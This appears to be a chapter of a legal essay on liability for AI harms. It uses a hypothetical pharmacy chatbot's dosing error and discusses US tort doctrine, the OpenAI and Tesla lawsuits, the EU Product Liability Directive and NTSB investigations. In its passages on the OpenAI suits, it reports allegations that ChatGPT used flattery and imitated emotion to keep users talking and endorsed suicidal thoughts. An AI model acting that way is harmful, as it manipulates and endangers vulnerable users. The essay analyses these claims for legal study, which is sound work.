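Courts rarely have such exact figures, but they can judge care in other ways. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts usually treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and that violating a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred can be conclusive. The family of Bowen Wan may be relying on that second argument. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine without a license when it designed the schedule for coming off her seizure medication. They can argue this without knowing which features produced the schedule.

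### When a finding starts to count

Hand's formula uses the probability of harm that a careful developer would have estimated when it made its decision. New research can therefore change what later developers owe their users without making earlier developers careless.

Suppose that in January a careful developer would put the chance of serious dosing errors at 0.1 percent. The expected loss is $50,000, too little to justify a $200,000 test. In March, researchers publish a trace of another developer's chatbot. They show that a popular collection of medical questions contains almost no questions about drugs taken weekly, and that fine-tuning on it gives a model a dominant daily-dosing feature. A careful developer that uses the same collection should now put the chance at 2 percent, which is above the 0.4 percent at which the test becomes worthwhile.

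| Decision | Probability to assume | Expected loss | Was the $200,000 test owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a chatbot in January | 0.1% | $50,000 | No |
| Release another in June, using the same collection | 2% | $1 million | Yes |
| Keep offering the January chatbot in June | 2% | $1 million | Yes |

The January chatbot was as dangerous before the research came out as afterward, but nobody had good reason to think so. Its developer can't rely on that ignorance forever. A carmaker loses control of a car when it sells it, but a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers decides every day whether to keep offering it.

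Emergent misalignment is a real example. Because of that finding, a company that fine-tunes a model on insecure code today has a reason to test it for malice that it did not have in 2024. But a trace of one model should raise the estimated risk for another only if the two probably share the mechanism. A developer whose training data included plenty of examples of drugs taken weekly could read the March paper and reasonably keep its estimate low.

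If the developer's own staff had found the feature in January and told nobody outside the company, the higher estimate would have applied to the developer immediately. A company that wants to avoid this might prefer that its staff not look for such features.

### What a developer should have foreseen

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that the companies best able to foresee harmful AI behavior currently have the least incentive to try. Foreseeability limits liability in negligence, because it would be unfair to make people pay for consequences that no reasonable person could have anticipated. According to Rane, people are good at anticipating one another but bad at anticipating AI systems, which can sound human while working quite differently. For example, one image classifier seemed to be excellent at recognizing wolves, but researchers found that it was really recognizing snow,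 which appeared in most of its pictures of wolves. A user would have had no reason to expect it to miss a wolf in a meadow, but the developer could have found out by testing it on a few such pictures.

Rane proposes judging each party by how responsibly it acted, given what it knew or should have known about the system's tendencies. Interpretability research helps by making more of those tendencies discoverable. Rane also thinks that if a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, even its makers would be unlikely to work out exactly what went wrong, since the data, the training objective and the circumstances would all have contributed. The argument still holds, because a company can know that its car tends to fail to detect pedestrians without knowing why.

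Rane stresses that AI systems are unpredictable, but a defendant could also use this to argue that nobody could have predicted the mistake. Rane replies that developers, unlike consumers, know to expect unexpected behavior. That is too general for most lawsuits, because the legal test is whether the company should have expected this kind of harm, and knowing that something might go wrong isn't enough.

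Rane may also be too confident that juries will refuse to blame users. Rane writes that the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash, was unconvinced by Tesla's argument that the driver should have been watching the road. The jury held Tesla liable in 2025, but it assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver.

Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a hypothetical case much like Carro and Lagnado's story about the hacked bank accounts. They think the developer could plausibly be liable, because the danger was at least arguably foreseeable. But they warn that judges sometimes call a harm unforeseeable because they think making the defendant pay would be unfair or unwise. A trace can show what a developer could have discovered, but a judge would still have to decide how far liability ought to extend.

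### Defects and excuses

A strict liability claim depends on whether the developer's product was defective, not on whether the developer was careful. Lawyers distinguish a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in one bottle, from a design defect, which affects every unit. Every copy of the chatbot has the same daily-dosing feature, so the feature is closer to a design defect, even though nobody designed it.

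In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's highest court set out two tests for a design defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most patients expect a pharmacy's chatbot not to tell them to take a poisonous dose, and the woman could say so without mentioning features. Under the second, a product is defective if its design caused the injury and the company can't prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

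A trace is more useful under this second test. Jurors may use hindsight when they assess how dangerous the design was, so a feature that researchers found only after the chatbot caused the overdose can be evidence of that danger. In a negligence case, the same discovery would not show that the developer had been careless. Even under the second test, jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible when the company made the product, not whether one is feasible now.

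Researchers could demonstrate one safer design in the courtroom by suppressing the feature and showing that the chatbot now answers "once a week." This would impress a jury, but it might not be a real alternative, because the design was not available if the developer had no tool for finding the feature when it released the chatbot. Suppressing the feature could also do harm elsewhere. Suppose that, in every 10,000 questions, it corrects 90 answers about weekly drugs but makes the chatbot tell 300 patients to take a daily heart medicine once a week. Most people would call that design more dangerous. The woman would do better to propose a more conventional design, such as adding weekly drugs to the fine-tuning data or sending every question about doses to a pharmacist.

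If the woman proves a defect and causation, the developer has to pay even if nobody there did anything wrong, because fault isn't an element of the claim. The developer therefore gains nothing by proving that it couldn't have known about the daily-dosing feature, unless she claims that it failed to warn of the risk. Even under strict liability, California requires a warning only about risks that were known or knowable at the time.

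Other states are less strict. Many follow a test published by the American Law Institute in 1998, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's *foreseeable* risks. A company can then argue that its product was not defective because it didn't know about the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mix of rules, some truly strict and others closer to negligence, that varies from state to state.

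### One overdose, three origins

How much a trace helps the woman depends on where the feature came from. First, suppose the developer chose fine-tuning data with almost no drugs taken weekly. Repeating the fine-tuning with better data removes the error, which links the overdose to that choice. The gap was easy to notice, so the woman has a strong negligence claim, and the trace adds little beyond showing how the gap led to the wrong answer. She also has a strong design defect claim if the court accepts that a chatbot is a product. She might be able to bring it against the pharmacy chain too, because strict liability can apply to retailers. The chain could then try to recover the damages from the developer.

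Now suppose the error arose from the pharmacy chain's standing instructions, which told the chatbot to give every patient one clear schedule in a single sentence and never to suggest asking a pharmacist. Researchers find that the daily-dosing feature is weak without these instructions and strong with them. This evidence would hurt the chain's case, although anyone could have shown the instructions' effect by deleting them and asking the question again. The developer might still share the fault. Businesses often want short answers, and a careful developer would have checked whether asking for them made its model less safe. A jury would have to divide the fault between the two companies.

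The woman's case is hardest to win if the error came from a training effect that nobody had yet observed. Here the developer used plenty of examples of weekly drugs and had pharmacists test the chatbot thoroughly. It then rewarded the model for sounding confident, which, for reasons nobody understood at the time, made the daily-dosing feature dominate in response to one unusual phrasing. Her negligence claim fails because the developer took sensible precautions against the harm it should have foreseen, a patient getting a wrong dose. The trace helps the defense by showing how obscure the cause was. In California she could still win under strict liability, perhaps by arguing that the chatbot should have referred her to a pharmacist. Once researchers publish the trace, the next developer to reward confidence in this way will have a weaker defense.

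### California's and Colorado's rules

In the last of these cases, California's AB 316 bars the developer from arguing that the model acquired the feature by itself and so caused the overdose. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025), and its wording, as FindLaw reproduces it, also applies to the pharmacy chain.

California senators amended *AB 316* (2025) on September 2, 2025, to clarify which defenses and evidence would remain. The bill still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault, so a developer can use the same trace for a permitted argument or a forbidden one. It may argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the error, or that the pharmacy's instruction produced it, but not that the overdose was the model's own doing. A judge would have to determine what the company was using the trace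 to prove.

Even with the law, the woman still has to prove every element of her claim, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee points out.

Colorado has a new rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers, but only in discrimination cases. The rule is part of a law that Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, to replace the state's earlier AI act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The rule will apply to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

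Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about people's access to opportunities and services such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. In a lawsuit over unlawful discrimination in such a decision, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer "based on their relative fault for the violation." Suppose a court awards $100,000 to a woman whom an employer's screening tool rejected, and researchers trace the rejection to a feature that lowers the score of anyone who attended a women's college. If a training history ties this feature to the developer's data, the court might make the developer pay $80,000. If the feature had no effect until the employer adjusted the tool to favor people like its existing staff, most of the fault would be the employer's.

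Under this rule, the developer owes nothing if the employer used the tool in a way the developer never intended, advertised or agreed to, even if the developer's own data produced the bias. The developer may still be liable under other state laws. The rule also does not let a court assign a share of the fault to the rejected applicant unless existing law already allows it. That should prevent some of the victim-blaming that Nguyen and colleagues observed in their experiment.

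Like California, Colorado doesn't accept the technology as an excuse. Using an automated system in one of these decisions is no defense to any obligation under state or federal law. Little of this would affect the woman with arthritis, because she isn't alleging discrimination and the law doesn't change product liability.

### The suits against OpenAI

Families began bringing claims of this kind against OpenAI in 2025. One of the earliest came from Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* claims strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same four claims and adds negligent undertaking, which means taking on a task to protect someone and doing it carelessly. Using both theories is sensible because the strict liability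 claims can survive if a jury decides that OpenAI was careful, and the negligence claims can survive if a judge decides that ChatGPT isn't a product.

The number of suits has grown quickly. In February 2026 a San Francisco court put twelve cases under common management (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

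*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports thirteen more lawsuits filed against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. They also allege that the company tested its models too little, ignored internal warnings, and used flattery and imitated emotion to keep people talking.

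Researchers might be able to connect some of this behavior to features inside the model. A trace showing that a flattery feature was active during a harmful conversation would support the claim that the model's design was at fault. Comparing training runs could then show whether the company's methods had strengthened that feature. But neither would help with the allegations about testing and warnings, for which the evidence is in OpenAI's records.

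A trace would also do little to answer OpenAI's main defenses. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that Adam Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT." It said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even a perfect account of how the model produced its answers could not settle the dispute over how those answers affected him.

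OpenAI has made a different argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company replied that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. American courts have sometimes found that knowledge creates a duty. Rane cites *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case in which a patient threatened to kill a particular woman and later did. The court held that a therapist who learns of such a danger can have a duty to protect the intended victim.

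Suppose a trace showed that features for planned violence had been active throughout the gunman's conversations. That wouldn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew he might be planning violence, because employees may never have seen the conversations. If the company had been monitoring those features and someone had dismissed an alert, the alert would give the plaintiff a much stronger argument.

A trace would be more useful in suits over medical advice, where the complaint is that particular answers were wrong. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A trace might explain why ChatGPT gave that advice, but he would still have to show that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without the advice.

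Despite the number of suits, court rulings have settled little so far. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. A Florida court departed from that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) when it let the strict liability claims go forward. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says the judge rejected the argument that product liability could never apply to software. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't mean the chatbot was defective.

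An April 2026 ruling against OpenAI was narrower. Stein-Erik Soelberg had killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state suit concerns her death, and his estate brought a federal suit over his. OpenAI argued that the federal case overlapped too much with the state one. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case proceed because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused either death. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described families in San Francisco who were still finding out whether they can hold the company legally responsible.

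## Who must open the model, and who loses when nobody can explain it

The families suing OpenAI need records that OpenAI holds, and the woman with arthritis would have the same problem. She has her blood tests and a phone with the chatbot's answer on it. The developer has the model's parameters, the training data, the test results and employees' messages about the release. The developer or the pharmacy chain has the log of her conversation. Nobody can trace the answer without the parameters, or repeat the fine-tuning without the data. If this evidence never comes out, or if experts study it and still can't explain the answer, the side with the burden of proof loses, which in most lawsuits is the injured person.

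Plaintiffs in American courts can demand relevant records before trial through a procedure called discovery. It works only if the company finds the records and hands them over.

### The data from a crashed Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing beside the SUV.

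Tesla blamed the driver, a defense that had worked before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, and the jury decided that Tesla was not to blame. But this time the victims were bystanders, and the judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective.

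The plaintiffs wanted to know what Autopilot had detected just before the crash, and Tesla said it didn't have the data. In 2024 the car's control units turned up with the Florida Highway Patrol. According to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, Tesla suggested switching them on to see what was left. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was helping the plaintiffs, strongly advised against it. Starting up a computer can overwrite what is stored on it. He worked from a copy instead, and within minutes he found the data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it, according to a Washington Post report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025). Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* reports that Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its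 own servers all along.

The Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua reports that the data showed that Autopilot had detected the pedestrians before the impact. Tesla's lawyer admitted that the company had handled the data clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything. According to a CBS News report quoted by the blog Pixel Envy, the plaintiffs' lawyers used the data in a video of the crash, which they considered their most important evidence.

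The data showed what the system had detected, but not how its network detected people or why the car didn't stop, so it was not a mechanistic explanation. Even so, the data made it much harder to argue that Autopilot had failed to detect two people at the side of the road. A chatbot's records could be useful in the same way. If the pharmacy's log showed that an automatic check had flagged the daily dose as dangerous and the app had displayed it anyway, jurors would probably care more about that than about the daily-dosing feature.

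In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and the driver 67 percent. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). The recovered data may have been decisive, but we can't know what the jury would have decided without it.

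Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is still pending. Several outside groups filed briefs supporting the company in July. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. A coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce objects to making carmakers adopt features that aren't standard, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million on the jury's figures.

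### Europe's new directive

European courts will soon get stronger powers to make companies produce such evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 product liability directive and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*).

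American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product, but in Europe, Article 4 of the directive defines products to include "raw materials and software." The preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires.

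Under Article 9, a claimant who presents "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim" can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The woman could probably meet that standard with a screenshot and her hospital records. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider trade secrets, so she probably wouldn't get a copy of the model. The court might let her expert run experiments on the developer's computers, with the results kept confidential. The developer can request evidence too, such as her phone, if it doubts her account of what she typed.

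A court can order disclosure only of evidence that is "at the defendant's disposal." That covers the parameters and the logs, but not a trace that nobody has made. The court can also require a company to present its evidence "in an easily accessible and easily understandable manner," if the cost and effort are proportionate. Nobody can understand billions of parameters, so the woman's lawyer could argue that the developer has to turn them into a trace. That argument probably stretches a rule about presenting evidence too far, but it will become more persuasive as tracing gets cheaper.

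Under Article 10, the woman still has to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. But the court presumes some of this in certain situations, unless the developer proves otherwise:

| What the court presumes | When it does so | What a trace could change |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | Little, since the problem is the missing evidence |
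| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Little, if ordinary tests show the violation |
| A defect | "An obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use caused the harm | Little, since the patient can point to the answer itself |
| Causation | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The developer might show that something else produced the answer |
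| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claim is likely to be true | It might remove the difficulty, and the presumption with it |

If nobody can explain the model, the woman could rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty, which Article 10 says may arise "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity." The preamble's examples include a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She could therefore lose the presumption if interpretability improved. If any competent expert could trace the answer in an afternoon, a court might decide that she should have hired one. That decision would be reasonable if the developer had let her expert examine the model, but not if it had resisted her requests for access.

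A developer could also use a trace to rebut a presumption. Suppose the woman proves that the model often confuses weekly and daily drugs when patients misspell the drugs' names, and the court presumes that this defect caused her poisoning. The developer then reruns her question, in which she had spelled the drug's name correctly, and shows that the daily-dosing feature was inactive and that the model had copied "every day" from a misprinted leaflet supplied by the pharmacy chain. That would be good evidence against the presumption, provided the developer's experts had ruled out other ways the model could have made the same mistake. But a trace showing how the daily-dosing feature produced the wrong dose would only confirm that the product was unsafe.

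If a trace shows that the pharmacy chain contributed to the harm as well as the developer, the woman can still collect the same amount from the developer. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution doesn't reduce a company's liability, though the injured person's own fault can. If both companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from either, and they can use the trace to dispute their shares. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. Under the European rule, the driver's fault would not have reduced what Tesla owed Angulo and Benavides's estate.

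### What nobody could have discovered

The developer may avoid liability under Article 11 if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the relevant time "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered." Because the standard is objective, the developer can't rely on its own ignorance. In 1997 the European Court of Justice interpreted a similar defense in the old directive as referring to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time.

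The defense depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. If a few hundred questions about weekly drugs would have exposed the error, the developer loses the defense even if nobody can explain the mechanism. Interpretability matters for errors that ordinary testing would miss, such as one that occurs only with a rare phrasing. If a published method could have found the overactive feature before release, the defense fails even if the developer never tried the method. If researchers had to invent a method after the overdose, their trace supports the defense. Each new method therefore narrows the defense for every developer, including those that do no interpretability research.

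The relevant time includes "the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control," and a developer that can still update its chatbot still controls it. The directive therefore seems to require the developer to keep up with research published after release. Suppose researchers publish a way to find such features after a chatbot's release but before it poisons a patient. The developer might argue that it only has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable at release, because the directive mentions the date of release *or* the period of control. But if a company could always choose the release date, the words about control would serve little purpose.

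Some patients won't face this defense at all. Under Article 18, member states that already disallow it can keep doing so, and others can abolish it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies that.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European who wants to prove that a developer was careless therefore still depends on national law.

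Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the product liability directive into national law, and many will probably be late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third of member states had published draft bills. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, from the same month, found that many states were making no progress and that differences were emerging among the rest. Until a state passes its law, a patient there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. A patient's right to see the developer's records may therefore depend, for a while, on which country she lives in.

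### Why a developer might prefer not to look

Courts can order a company to hand over its findings about a risk, but a company that never investigated has none. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing them. (Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, also worked on the 2024 paper by van der Merwe and colleagues.) Studying a risk creates evidence that the model can cause harm. It also creates evidence that the developer knew, which can expose it to punitive damages. Bad publicity would discourage some investigations even if nobody could sue.

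In a hypothetical case, a chatbot's dosing errors have a 10 percent chance of doing $1 million in harm. Finding and fixing the problem would cost $50,000 and reduce that chance to 1 percent. If the developer never investigates, injured patients have a 30 percent chance of winning a lawsuit, because they can't show what an investigation would have found. If it investigates and patients are hurt anyway, its own records raise their chance of winning to 70 percent and add a 20 percent chance of $5 million in punitive damages.

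| | Developer doesn't investigate | Developer investigates and repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work | $0 | $50,000 |
| Chance of the harm | 10% | 1% |
| Expected payment if the harm occurs | $300,000 | $1.7 million |
| Developer's total expected cost | $30,000 | $67,000 |
| Expected harm to patients | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The investigation would prevent $90,000 of expected harm for $50,000, so by Learned Hand's formula the developer would be careless to skip it. But skipping it saves the developer $37,000, and the fear of punitive damages accounts for only $10,000 of that. Even if the developer's records never counted against it, the investigation would cost more than the $30,000 the developer expects to pay if it does nothing. In this example, the main problem is that developers who don't investigate so rarely have to pay.

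Ramakrishnan acknowledges that a company can use its research to show that it was careful, but thinks strict liability would at best partly solve the problem. Evidence of wrongdoing would still tend to increase damages, and the injured person would still have to prove causation. That can be hard if the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, instead of offering the model through its own servers, which can log how people use it. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model was involved. Under either liability rule, this gives developers a reason to publish the parameters, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, they at least have to consider that a jury might call the choice careless.

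The same incentives affect makers of chemicals and cars, but regulators can order those companies to test their products and report hazards. American AI developers face much weaker oversight, although California and New York now require the largest ones to have safety frameworks and report certain incidents. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because the companies employ so many of the leading experts that society depends on them to discover the risks.

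Ramakrishnan doesn't measure how much research the threat of lawsuits prevents, and developers do publish some despite that threat. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI described the toxic persona feature, and Lindsey and colleagues explained mistakes made by one of Anthropic's commercial models. But neither team traced an answer that had injured a customer, and a company's lawyers would probably most want to prevent that kind of research.

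### Reaching a jury without an explanation

Judges can dismiss a negligence claim before a jury hears it if the injured person has no evidence that the defendant was careless. Ramakrishnan proposes that a clear malfunction by an AI model should be enough evidence. The woman would show the jury the chatbot's answer, and the jury could infer without expert testimony that the developer had been careless. Under a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

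Courts already allow similar inferences. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, a jury can infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless. Many states also treat a product's clear malfunction as evidence of a defect. For AI, Ramakrishnan suggests allowing the inference when a system does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety. If a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a poisonous dose, that should count as violating such an expectation.

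The proposal would help people who can't find an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent evaluators used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to the models. An expert who testified against a developer could lose that access.

But the inference may be weaker for a chatbot than for a barrel. If the 40 million people who consult ChatGPT about health care each day asked one question each, and only one answer in ten million was dangerously wrong, there would still be four dangerous answers a day. A single dangerous answer is therefore weak evidence that the developer was careless. The error rate would be much better evidence, and the developer is in the best position to know it. That is a reason to prefer the stronger version of the proposal, under which the developer has to produce its test results or lose.

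The woman would also have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused her injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, argues that models are so opaque that it will be difficult to prove a skipped safety test would have prevented a particular answer. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement in such situations. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury can infer that the negligence caused it. So a patient who got the wrong dose after the developer skipped its dosing tests could probably get her case to a jury. The developer could still use a trace to show that the tests would have missed the error.

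Weil also argues that negligence law can't deal with dangerous behavior that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because there is no precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that the developer could have decided not to release the model. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behavior impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions. The lawsuits are too new for this to prove much, but a company would understandably not want to tell a jury that it had sold something it couldn't control.

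Ramakrishnan argues that courts don't need to understand a model's internals, just as they don't need neuroscience to judge a careless driver. They can instead examine the company's policies, its decision to release the model and how often the model causes harm. Morse takes much the same view of neuroscience in judging offenders.

### Making it worthwhile to look

Lawmakers could require developers to keep the evidence needed for a trace. When a user reports a serious injury, the developer would have to save the conversation, the deployer's instructions and the exact version of the model, along with its training and testing records. Experts could then rerun the question. Storing conversations about people's health reduces their privacy, so the duty should probably cover only reported injuries. The duty also wouldn't require the developer to study what it had saved.

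Courts could then draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence was unfavorable to the company that should have had it. The directive's presumption of a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence is a version of this. American judges can impose harsher penalties. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that a family in a separate case asked a Florida court for sanctions that would end the case, claiming that Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over impact test records.

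An adverse inference could also change whether the developer investigates. Suppose the law required dosing tests, and patients' chance of winning rose from 30 to 90 percent if a developer had no test results to show. In the earlier example, skipping the investigation would then cost the developer an expected $90,000, compared with $67,000 for investigating. The inference would sometimes be wrong, because a company can lose the records of a safe product, and the developer should be allowed to rebut it.

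Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead increase the damages a developer owes if it didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or didn't hire independent investigators. In the example, the damages would have to more than double to make the investigation worthwhile, because patients would still win only 30 percent of the time.

Protecting disclosures would instead make knowledge less dangerous to the company. American federal courts already do this for repairs. If the developer suppresses the daily-dosing feature after the overdose, the woman generally can't use that repair to prove negligence or a defect. Many courts don't extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair, so she could still use the developer's own trace against it. Lawmakers could protect the trace too, as some countries protect accident reports, but then she might lose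 her best evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the developer's analysis but not the model, logs and test results behind it, so that her expert could repeat the work. In the example, protection alone would not persuade the developer to investigate, because investigating would still cost more than doing nothing.

No-fault compensation would pay the woman without anyone having to explain the model. Ramakrishnan cites a 2019 proposal by Jin Yoshikawa for a universal insurance scheme that would replace most lawsuits over the AI injuries it covered. The directive also lets member states use compensation schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue", when no company is liable or the liable company is insolvent. Such a scheme would be most valuable when a careful developer's model makes an undiscoverable error. Somebody would still have to decide whether the chatbot had caused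 the injury, which is hard when the patient was already ill. If every developer paid the same contribution, a careless one would save money by skipping its tests, so contributions would need to rise with the number of injuries a company's models caused.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would fully remove the incentive to avoid looking, and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate and should give independent examiners the power to check that they do. With a legal right of access, examiners would no longer need a developer's permission to study its models. They could still own shares in the developer, so the law would have to deal with that too.

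## What incident investigations do with causes and blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency, investigates plane crashes and some accidents on roads, railways and water. It establishes causes and recommends changes but does not decide who was at fault. In 2018 it investigated the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, and its report is a good guide to what an outside examiner could learn about a harmful AI system. No similar agency investigates chatbots, so their developers mostly investigate themselves.

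### Cause without fault

International aviation rules take the same approach. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), issued by the UN's aviation agency, makes preventing accidents, not assigning blame or liability, the only aim of a safety investigation.

One reason is that many causes worth removing are nobody's fault. The median near where the self-driving car hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, had a decorative brick X that looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing there. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. The Board never established how Herzberg had reached the median, so the bricks may have played no part. The city could still remove them without deciding whether their designer had been careless.

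Another reason is that investigators need people to talk, and a mechanic who expects a lawsuit has good reason to say as little as possible. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on prosecutions after aviation accidents, a speaker called the ability to gather information from employees one of the Board's most important tools and warned against making human error a crime.

Congress therefore keeps the Board's conclusions out of damages suits. Under the U.S. Code, "no part of a report of the Board" about an accident can be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages from that accident. Chief Judge Edwards (1999) applied this rule in *Chiron Corporation v. National Transportation Safety Board*, a case about a Federal Express plane whose cargo had caught fire. Investigators suspected that a DNA synthesizer on board had started the fire. Its owner and its manufacturer thought the fire might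 have started elsewhere and demanded the cargo list, because they feared Federal Express would use the Board's report against them in court. Edwards dismissed their case, partly because no court could admit the report.

The rule excludes the Board's own report, which contains its conclusions, but courts may admit the factual reports that individual investigators write. A federal regulation, the eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, distinguishes the two. In a suit over Herzberg's death, jurors could probably have read the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, written by the group that examined the driving system, but not the Board's conclusion that Uber had an inadequate safety culture. Experts can't easily introduce such conclusions in their testimony, either. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter company's case in which the judge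 excluded both the Board's report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

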